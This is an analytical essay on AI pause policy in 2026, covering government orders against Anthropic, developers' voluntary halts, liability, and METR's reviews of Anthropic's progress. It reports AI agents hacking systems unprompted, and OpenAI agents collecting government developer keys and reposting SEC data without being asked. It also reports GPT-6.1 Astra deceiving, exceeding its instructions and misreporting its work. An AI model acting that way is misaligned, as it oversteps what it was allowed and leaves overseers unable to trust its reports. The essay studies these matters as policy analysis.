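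On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth had not given the company the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

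The designation did not stop Anthropic from training or releasing models. It restricted who could buy from the company, which by August was still on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. The case is therefore poor evidence of how a government would run a pause, but better evidence of how officials might behave if they could order one. They punished a developer for insisting on limits, and a threat to block its next model would have been much more frightening than the loss of defence contracts. A government could use that threat to make a company remove safeguards, which is the opposite of what supporters of a pause want.

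### The export-control order and the case for safeguards

A separate order on 12 June came closer to a pause. The government ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To comply, the company had to switch both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration and said the model found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

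The Commerce Department lifted the controls about two and a half weeks later. Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the department never explained them. Anthropic may have been wrong about how serious the problem was, or the officials may have overreacted. Without an explanation, outsiders can't tell which, or rule out that the quarrel with the Pentagon played a part.

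The order poses a problem for both groups of critics. Those who fear capture have to explain why the government used the power first against Anthropic, the company they accuse of seeking it. Those who fear the state are right that officials can act abruptly and in secret, but the officials did this under existing law. Even if Congress refused to create a new power to pause AI, the government could still switch off a model in an evening.

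A new law could make such orders harder to abuse. If officials had been required to publish their reasons, outside researchers could have tested Anthropic's claim that other models found the same flaws. Officials could give secret details to a judge. If orders expired after a fixed time, officials would have to justify renewing them, and a quick hearing would spare a company the six months that Anthropic waited for Lin's final ruling. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had most of these features. Congress could also deny the power to any department that buys AI from the companies it regulates, so that nobody could use a safety order to win a contract dispute.

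Courts are a weaker protection than they seem, because judges often defer to officials who cite national security, as two of the three judges in Washington did. Judges can review an order more easily if the law sets a specific test. With expert help, a judge can check whether a model gives a novice working instructions for making a pathogen, but not a claim as vague as "the model poses a risk."

The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) objects that Amodei's November plan would let regulators stop a model without showing that it was an imminent danger, simply because the company had not met the government's standard for a model that capable. This is a real drawback, but requiring proof of imminent danger would rule out most precautionary pauses. A reasonable compromise is to publish the standard in advance and apply it to every developer, so that officials at least can't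 invent one for a particular company.

### A pause that never ends

Even an honest government might find a pause hard to end. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he defined this as legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delay the spread of advanced AI by at least ten years compared with no government intervention.

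Barnett thought an indefinite pause could happen in three ways. Governments might ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They might pass rules so strict that they amount to a ban, which is how he sees nuclear power in the United States, where capacity has barely grown since 1990. Or they might keep extending a temporary halt. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended part of its nuclear programme for three months. The suspension became part of a plan to phase out nuclear power, and the country shut its last reactors in 2023.

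Barnett expected an AI pause to be extended by default, mainly because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. Passing more tests won't rule out the possibility that a model is hiding its intentions. Computing power would also accumulate during a pause, so capabilities might jump when training resumed. The longer the pause lasted, the bigger the jump could be, and the more reluctant a government would be to let training resume. People who feared for their jobs would also have reason to keep the ban.

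He also worried that a pause would get harder to enforce every year as training gets cheaper. He cited estimates that the price of computing halves every two to three years, and that better methods halve the computing needed for a given result roughly every nine months. The estimate for methods came from computer vision and was very uncertain. If both rates held for ten years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $6,000. If a pause made both kinds of progress half as fast, the run would still cost only about $2.5 million.

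At first, inspectors would only need to watch a few large data centres. Later they would have to watch thousands of companies and universities, and eventually people at home. To stop AI methods from improving, governments would also have to restrict what researchers publish. Barnett concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades might require a global police state, though he admitted this depended on how well countries could cooperate.

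This argument is strong against a ban with no end date, such as the one in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. It is much weaker against a six-month halt, which would end before training became cheap enough to need that kind of surveillance. Barnett objected far less to a brief pause.

A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, would help keep a short pause short. It prevents a pause from continuing just because nobody gets around to ending it, and it makes supporters vote for each extension in public. It can't stop a majority that wants to continue, and Germany's three-month limit didn't save its reactors. A legislature could also require a larger majority for each renewal, say 50% for the first and 60% for the second.

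Part of Barnett's case is weaker now than when he made it. He accepted that a police state would be better than an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent, but wrote that the arguments for catastrophe seemed "divorced from any firm empirical evidence" about real systems. Since then, models from three developers have hacked real systems without anyone telling them to. This makes a pause easier to justify, but doesn't reduce the risk that it would be hard to end.

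### The cost of delayed benefits

A pause also delays whatever good AI would have done. In September Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that he had survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. If he is right about the cures, some people who died during a pause would otherwise have lived.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would eventually prevent a fifth of those deaths, or 12 million a year, and that a pause delays this by exactly its own length. A six-month pause would then lead to 6 million additional deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, it would save more lives than were lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. A ten-year pause would lead to 120 million additional deaths and would have to lower the chance by more than 1.5 points.

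The assumptions are invented, and a real pause on training would probably do less harm, since doctors and scientists could keep using existing models. But the sum shows why people who agree about the benefits can disagree about a pause. Someone who thinks six months of safety research would cut the risk by a percentage point should want the pause, while someone who thinks the whole risk is one in a million should not. Its length also matters, because the harm grows with every month, while researchers will probably make their most useful safety discoveries early in the pause.

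Some philosophers would count future people as well. Barnett cites Nick Bostrom's argument that a delay of over 10 million years could be worth it if it reduced existential risk by one percentage point, because so many people might live in the future. Barnett finds this unconvincing, partly because it requires treating people alive today as replaceable and assuming that a civilisation that waited millions of years would turn out as good as ours might.

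### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would rather governments prepare for harm from AI than restrict it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they say they expect AI to change society gradually, over decades, as electricity did. They argue that restriction is dangerous because limiting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations would require increasingly intrusive enforcement and make everyone depend on those organisations not to fail. Preparing for harm would mean strengthening the defences around AI. Email filters and browsers, for example, can stop a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it.

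In July 2026, 235 companies made a similar argument in a letter defending open-weight models (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). They warned that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", and said that open models let many more researchers find and fix problems. The signers included Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon, which sell chips or computing to people who run such models, so some on this side also stand to benefit from the position they defend.

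The break-in at Hugging Face gives some support to the argument for resilience, because the company contained the intrusion itself and no regulator had to know in advance that the prototype was dangerous. But the agents had already done some damage before the company stopped them, and a company with weaker security might not have noticed them.

Building resilience takes time, which a pause can provide. When Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models and gave selected organisations early access, defenders had a few months to fix flaws before attackers could use similar models to find them. Resilience to biological threats is harder to build, because a new vaccine takes months to make and billions of people need it. Resilience is also a much better answer to fraud and hacking than to a permanent loss of control over AI, because a society can learn only from failures it survives.

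### Leaving the power unassigned

If nobody has the power to pause the industry, each developer's executives decide for their own company. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI in September that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence if they didn't want to. He rejected both an exemption from competition law and a government approval process, arguing that product liability already gives the companies reason to be careful.

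Product liability lets people sue a company whose product harms them. From 9 December 2026 the European Union will apply strict liability to software, so victims won't have to prove that the company was careless. Liability has an advantage over a regulator because no official decides in advance who may build what.

But a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth, and nobody could sue it after an accident that killed everyone. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion considers a project with a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the developer can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. It would gain from any project that earned more than $10 billion, even though society would need a benefit of $200 billion to break even.

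Karpf, who distrusts Amodei as much as Sacks does, calls the present race between a few unrestrained companies "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". Their executives face few of the limits that critics would want on a regulator. They don't have to hold a hearing, publish their reasons or justify a decision again after 90 days.

An executive who pauses for a bad reason stops only one company, while a regulator who makes the same mistake can stop the whole industry. But an executive who wrongly decides to continue can put everybody at risk, and under Sacks's approach nobody could stop that company before the damage was done.

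## Whether developers stop when it costs them

If nobody outside a company can stop it, whether it stops depends largely on its executives. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had "tried to prioritize caution over speed and prudence over profit". In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models they could have sold, and OpenAI halted training twice. But Anthropic also withdrew its promise to pause alone, and OpenAI's executives ignored warnings from their own staff. How much we can learn from any of these stops about a longer pause depends on how much the company lost by stopping.

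### Releases held back

Anthropic's first example dates from before it had a product. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that the company delayed its first version of Claude by roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the new technology was. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before Claude came out, and became the best-known AI company in the world. Nobody knew beforehand how much a chatbot would be worth, so Anthropic probably gave up more than it expected to.

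By April 2026 Anthropic had a much better idea of what it was giving up. Amodei estimated that restricting Claude Mythos Preview used up much of the company's lead over its rivals. This was a sacrifice, but Anthropic still had the model. A company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one, so holding back a release reduces its sales without necessarily slowing its research.

OpenAI's clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps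 GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the authorised scope of a task and the other on reporting what it had done.

OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after bad test results, without a regulator telling it to, which is how supporters of company control would want a developer to behave. But the sacrifice was smaller than it sounds. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer than planned for an upgrade. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, because an assistant that misreports its own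 work is a bad product.

Withdrawing a model that customers already pay for is harder than delaying a new one. Anthropic did this in June, but only because of the government's export-control order. The order took its best models off the market for 20 days, according to Parekh (2026), *'All Together Now' in AI*. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes acts because someone forces it to. That seems about right, and it applies to OpenAI too.

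### Training halted

Of the two developers, only OpenAI has announced a halt to training already under way. Its first halt followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. The halt was partial, as the ABC News headline *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) indicates.

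The second came in September. On Friday the 25th, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching US government websites. Agents looking at the Department of Education's site had found developer keys for government data, though they collected only public information. Others had taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company halted the training within hours. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

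In October OpenAI said it had resumed reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results, and had gone back to using its most advanced models internally. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company first tightened its security and cut off internet access for frontier training. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, after an 11-day halt, which would mean the halt began several days before OpenAI announced it.

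The eleven-day pause was short, but OpenAI used it to fix a specific problem, and its rivals were under no obligation to stop too. The episode is limited as evidence because OpenAI made every judgment itself. An outsider can check whether a training cluster has internet access, but not whether executives are "confident". OpenAI also stopped after its agents had misbehaved in public, when continuing would have been embarrassing, and the repair took less than two weeks. A company might behave differently if the danger were a model that could be hiding its intentions, and if no outsider had noticed the problem and nobody knew how to fix it.

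### Promises to pause

No leading developer paused training in response to the 2023 open letter. In May, Google announced it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4. Musk signed the letter while setting up xAI, which released its first model in November. But Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, so OpenAI may have kept to the letter's terms for a while by accident. The developers had never agreed to stop, so none of this counts as heavily against them as breaking their own promises would.

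In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures they required. The policy allowed an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rival acting recklessly, but the commitment would normally apply whatever other companies were doing.

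Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. *TIME* reported that Anthropic now promised to delay development only if its leaders thought both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". In the policy, Anthropic similarly argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic also argued that tests had given less clear answers than it had hoped, and that governments had done less than it expected.

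The first reason is a good one, and the company that pauses alone does worst in the two-company game described earlier. But anyone could have made the same argument in 2023, when Anthropic promised to pause anyway. By 2026, Anthropic was much more likely to have to keep that promise, and keeping it was much more likely to cost a great deal of money.

The new condition also limits how long Anthropic would stop. If it is three months ahead and halts because the risk looks serious, its rivals will catch up after about three months, and it can then start again because it is no longer in the lead. Under such a rule, a company that believes it is in second place has no reason to stop, and if two companies each think the other is ahead, neither will stop.

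OpenAI's safety framework has included a clause with a similar effect since April 2025. OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. On an invented ten-point scale, if a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards rated 3, OpenAI could in principle lower its own from 8 to 4. The duty to announce this is valuable because outsiders would at least know that the standard had dropped, but a company's strictness under such a clause depends partly on how its least careful competitor behaves.

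Employees of the developers described the same pressure in their July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them have signed. The signatories, who know from the inside how their companies make decisions, asked Washington for help.

The February change also drew public criticism. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. They accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the abandoned commitment to pause. By 24 November the organisers had counted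 more than 1,000 signatures.

The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. They presumably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead, so their joint complaint is mostly that the company's conduct doesn't match its warnings. That complaint fairly describes Anthropic's conduct in February but fits the Mythos delay less well. The statement also doesn't show that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors.

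In his November essay, published 12 days later, Amodei gave a general answer to the charge of racing, though he may not have had the statement in mind. He denied that the race to the top means hurrying to finish safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe version. He admitted to many mistakes, but thought Anthropic's record supported the strategy overall. Mowshowitz, who considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", replied that the company is racing to superintelligence as well as to the top, and that it pushes its rivals to do both.

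### Warnings inside OpenAI

Developers announce their own restraint, but the public usually learns that executives ignored a warning only if somebody leaks it. The published record probably makes companies look more careful than they are. One such leak appeared the day after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

Two OpenAI employees wrote to top executives months before the Hugging Face break-in, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures.

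Current employees and outside security researchers told the newspaper that this was part of a pattern. According to Yang (2026), who summarised the newspaper's report for the Chinese site DoNews, researchers had found flaws that exposed OpenAI staff's internal messages, the company's source code and ChatGPT users' conversations. Yang writes that OpenAI at first paid little attention when the researchers reported these flaws. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and fixes reported flaws promptly. He acknowledged that it needed to improve its safety work faster, and said it had slowed some of its AI development.

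A few days later David Robinson, who had just left OpenAI after more than three years, made a broader complaint in *The Atlantic*. He had helped write the company's framework for dealing with dangerous models and had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier releases. According to a Xinhua report in The Beijing News (2026), he said OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next without the caution he thought necessary. Robinson wants developers to copy aviation and nuclear power, where several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster.

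This case is close to the question of a pause because employees wanted more monitoring, which would have cost OpenAI far less than halting a training run, and executives refused because of a release date. Two emails and a resignation don't prove that OpenAI always puts its schedule first, and staff at any large company can point to a warning that someone should have heeded. But the executives had a stronger reason to stop in September than in the spring, since by then the accident had happened and had drawn worldwide attention. Ignoring the next warning may also be more expensive. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, predicted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) that the newspaper's headline would be "Exhibit One" if anyone sued the company.

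### Anthropic's November measures

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining of its next frontier model, due to start in November, until January at the earliest. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance the frontier to safety projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. These steps are unusual because no accident prompted them. Amodei said the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety*).

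Anthropic had already paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, were not good enough for those models. It had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The limit on employees matters because delaying a release does not restrict internal use.

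Sceptics can point to the timing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) observes that Anthropic called for a pause mechanism in June, days after reportedly filing confidentially to sell shares. The November measures came 11 days after the sale raised $81 billion. A company might well want to look responsible before selling shares, and can better afford a delay afterwards. But a newly listed company also has shareholders who dislike missed launches. The dates alone don't settle Anthropic's motives, so it is more useful to ask how much time the measures gain.

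The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, used its own simulation of AI progress to estimate the effect of delaying a pretraining run. In the simulation, better AI speeds up research, which in turn produces better AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that delaying one run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7% of the delay.

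The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues. If its researchers find a better training method in December, they can use it in the run that starts in January, which should produce a better model than a run begun in November. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the delay, and nobody can check its forecast. It also doesn't measure improvements in security and alignment, which were Anthropic's reason for wanting the six weeks. Still, the company would have to stop much more than one run to hold back capabilities for long.

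Anthropic's other measure, the 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research, would apply to each new model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calculated the longest total delay this could cause. He assumed that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond Anthropic's control and that all progress stops during each wait, so the waits would add 6 × 14 = 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would add 360 to 540 days.

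But progress wouldn't stop, because researchers would keep working with the previous model. Suppose a new model lets them work *s* times as fast as the old one. In a wait of *w* days, they do work that would have taken *w*/*s* days with the new model, so the wait delays them by only *w* − *w*/*s* days. The table shows the total delay over six generations for two invented values of *s*, next to Häggström's assumption.

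| Wait after each model | All progress stops | New model doubles research speed | New model adds 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 42 days | 14 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 180 days | 60 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 270 days | 90 days |

More detailed simulations give results in the same range. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They also attribute the short delays to research continuing with an AI system that is only slightly behind. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't confirm each other, and Lifland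 stresses that the uncertainty is wide. But the delays in both are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

Amodei wants longer waits but won't adopt them without a guarantee that competitors will do the same. Häggström objects mainly on moral grounds, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, unconditionally. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and proposing to slow to 50, when the only sensible thing is to stop. After the November essay, he thought 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. He supports what campaigners call SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness".

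Whether the principle helps depends on what the other companies do. If Anthropic stopped for good and a competitor was two months behind, the competitor would reach the same point about two months later than Anthropic would have. Any benefit beyond that delay would come from the shock persuading other companies and governments, and supporters of SURA are counting mainly on that shock. It could be large, since no leading developer has ever quit the race, but for the same reason nobody has any evidence of how large.

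### What would count as a real test

A developer would convincingly demonstrate restraint if it stopped at great expense, on a trigger it had announced in advance, while its rivals continued. All the stops so far happened while at least some rivals were free to continue, and a few were expensive, but none began because a model had crossed a threshold made public in advance.

An announced trigger matters because a company without one decides whether to stop after seeing both the test result and how much stopping would cost. A developer could get ten worrying results in a year and stop only for the two where stopping costs least. The public would hear about two responsible decisions and never learn of the other eight. If the developer had published its trigger and outsiders saw the results, they would also know when it had failed to stop.

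OpenAI came close to such a test in July, when its prototype may have reached the "critical" level of risk at which the company had promised to halt development. OpenAI paused some training but didn't confirm at the time whether the model had reached that level. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the next best case because test results led directly to it, but the company was applying its own standard to a single launch.

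A developer could also have a defensible reason for refusing to stop on its own. Anthropic's current policy in effect rules out a long stop while others are ahead, because the company believes it would help the least careful companies. If that is right, a developer that won't stop on its own isn't necessarily acting in bad faith, but the public still can't rely on it to stop.

Anthropic will face a smaller version of the test in January. Amodei has said the company could delay pretraining further "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Currently, only Anthropic can know whether it is satisfied. It could publish what it needs to achieve before the run begins and ask the METR team already in its offices to report whether it has done so. If the report were unfavourable and Anthropic waited until spring while OpenAI and Google kept training, that would be better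 evidence of restraint than anything either company did in 2026.

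## Whether outsiders know enough, soon enough

One argument for letting developers govern a pause is that outsiders can't judge how a developer's safety work is going. The staff who build a model have watched it train and can compare it with unreleased models that nobody else has seen. If outsiders can't make that judgment, a METR report on Anthropic in January would not be useful. METR assessed Anthropic twice in the autumn of 2026, once with little access and once with a great deal, so comparing the two assessments can show how much the access helped.

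### The October review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the models the company had on 15 July. In the section on misalignment, Anthropic argues that a catastrophe is unlikely because the models probably can't do much harm in secret, they probably don't have severe hidden faults in their aims, and the company would probably catch or limit much of the harm they attempted.

Three METR reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, worked only from the internal version of this report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess, published on 20 October, was that the risk was indeed low. But they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident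 that its methods would detect a higher risk. Even with this limited access, they could read examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If a developer's models are safe because they are weak, its next models may not be safe. The October finding will therefore hold only for a limited time, which depends on how fast capabilities are improving.

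### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR studied how fast Anthropic is improving its models from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also gave METR test scores for unreleased models and its forecasts for a future one.

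The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that this number had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was only 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

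METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, the kind that software can grade. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and found no bottleneck holding progress back. They also report that there was some disagreement within the METR team and that the speed-up might not extend to messier work.

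In July, METR (2026) had approached the same question with a simple economic model. It concluded only that it couldn't rule out a substantial acceleration and that the developers had more relevant data they could release. By November, METR had seen such data at one developer and could give a number without having to train a frontier model. Anthropic "broadly" agreed with the conclusions.

Skilled outsiders without the data did much worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The unreleased models make it hard to believe that capabilities jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise improved at the old rate, but someone looking only at released models could argue this. So the developers' advantage seems to come more from having the data than from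 being the only ones who can understand it.

### The redactions

Anthropic let METR see the evidence but didn't let it share most of the best evidence with anyone else. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. A second opinion would be most useful on this evidence, but nobody outside the two organisations can give one without seeing it.

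The missing material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing speed-up to AI and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Both matter for a pause because if AI is causing the speed-up, better models could increase it, and if there are no bottlenecks, it won't stop by itself. Earlier in the year, METR had assessed the risk that AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. A likely explanation for the difference is that rivals can gain more from knowing how Anthropic speeds up its research than from knowing how its agents misbehave.

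Readers can still work out a fair amount from what remains after redaction. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much more researchers would have to get done for capabilities to improve twice as fast, without seeing the unredacted report. Capabilities depend on how much computing power goes into training and how well the training methods use it. If only the methods are improving faster than before, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which also need computing power. If the two inputs are equally important, progress on methods rises with the square root of labour, so two to three times the progress takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra's final guess was that researchers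 would have to get about 10 times as much done. Anthropic staff informally put the figure at about 12.

The two figures match, which is encouraging, but both are uncertain. METR's earlier research found that people are bad at answering survey questions of this kind.

Parliament has obtained less access than METR. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne has the better argument. Anthropic says it is withholding the information because rivals could use it, and the committee is not a rival, although it might leak a confidential copy.

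### A threshold that Anthropic judged for itself

Anthropic's own safety framework also has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", as Cotra explains. Anthropic crosses it when it observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and when AI automation is a plausible cause of the speedup.

Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks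 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from July's models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Cotra read METR's report in early November and thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently" do so. On 10 November, the company said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

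METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of the threshold of 2, as did Anthropic's private view, so being inside the company didn't settle the question. But Anthropic could choose which version of its doubts to publish, and it published the more reassuring one. If crossing the threshold had triggered a compulsory pause, an estimate of 1.97 instead of 2 might have been worth billions of dollars to the company making it.

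Outsiders can also catch plain mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR judged the evidence inadequate and would probably have rejected the conclusion on that basis alone. It accepted the conclusion because it had run its own tests of Opus 4.6 and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. METR could make these checks only because Opus 4.6 was on sale. If a company never releases a model, outsiders depend on whatever the company agrees to give them.

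### Government testers

Governments have their own testing bodies, chiefly CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain. According to UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the Foreign Office told an MP on 3 December that AISI still tests the most capable models before deployment. Testing at that stage can miss models that a developer keeps for internal use.

Outsiders' access in Britain still depends largely on the developers' cooperation. In a September letter, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the Commons science committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face break-in, and what rules there were for reporting such incidents. In UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), the business committee asked the companies whether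 they should decide for themselves which models need independent testing.

AISI, the larger of the two bodies, had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Congress allowed up to $10 million for 2024 for the American institute that became CAISI. Anthropic and Accenture plan to invest at least $400 million a year in embedded evaluation, roughly four times those two public budgets combined.

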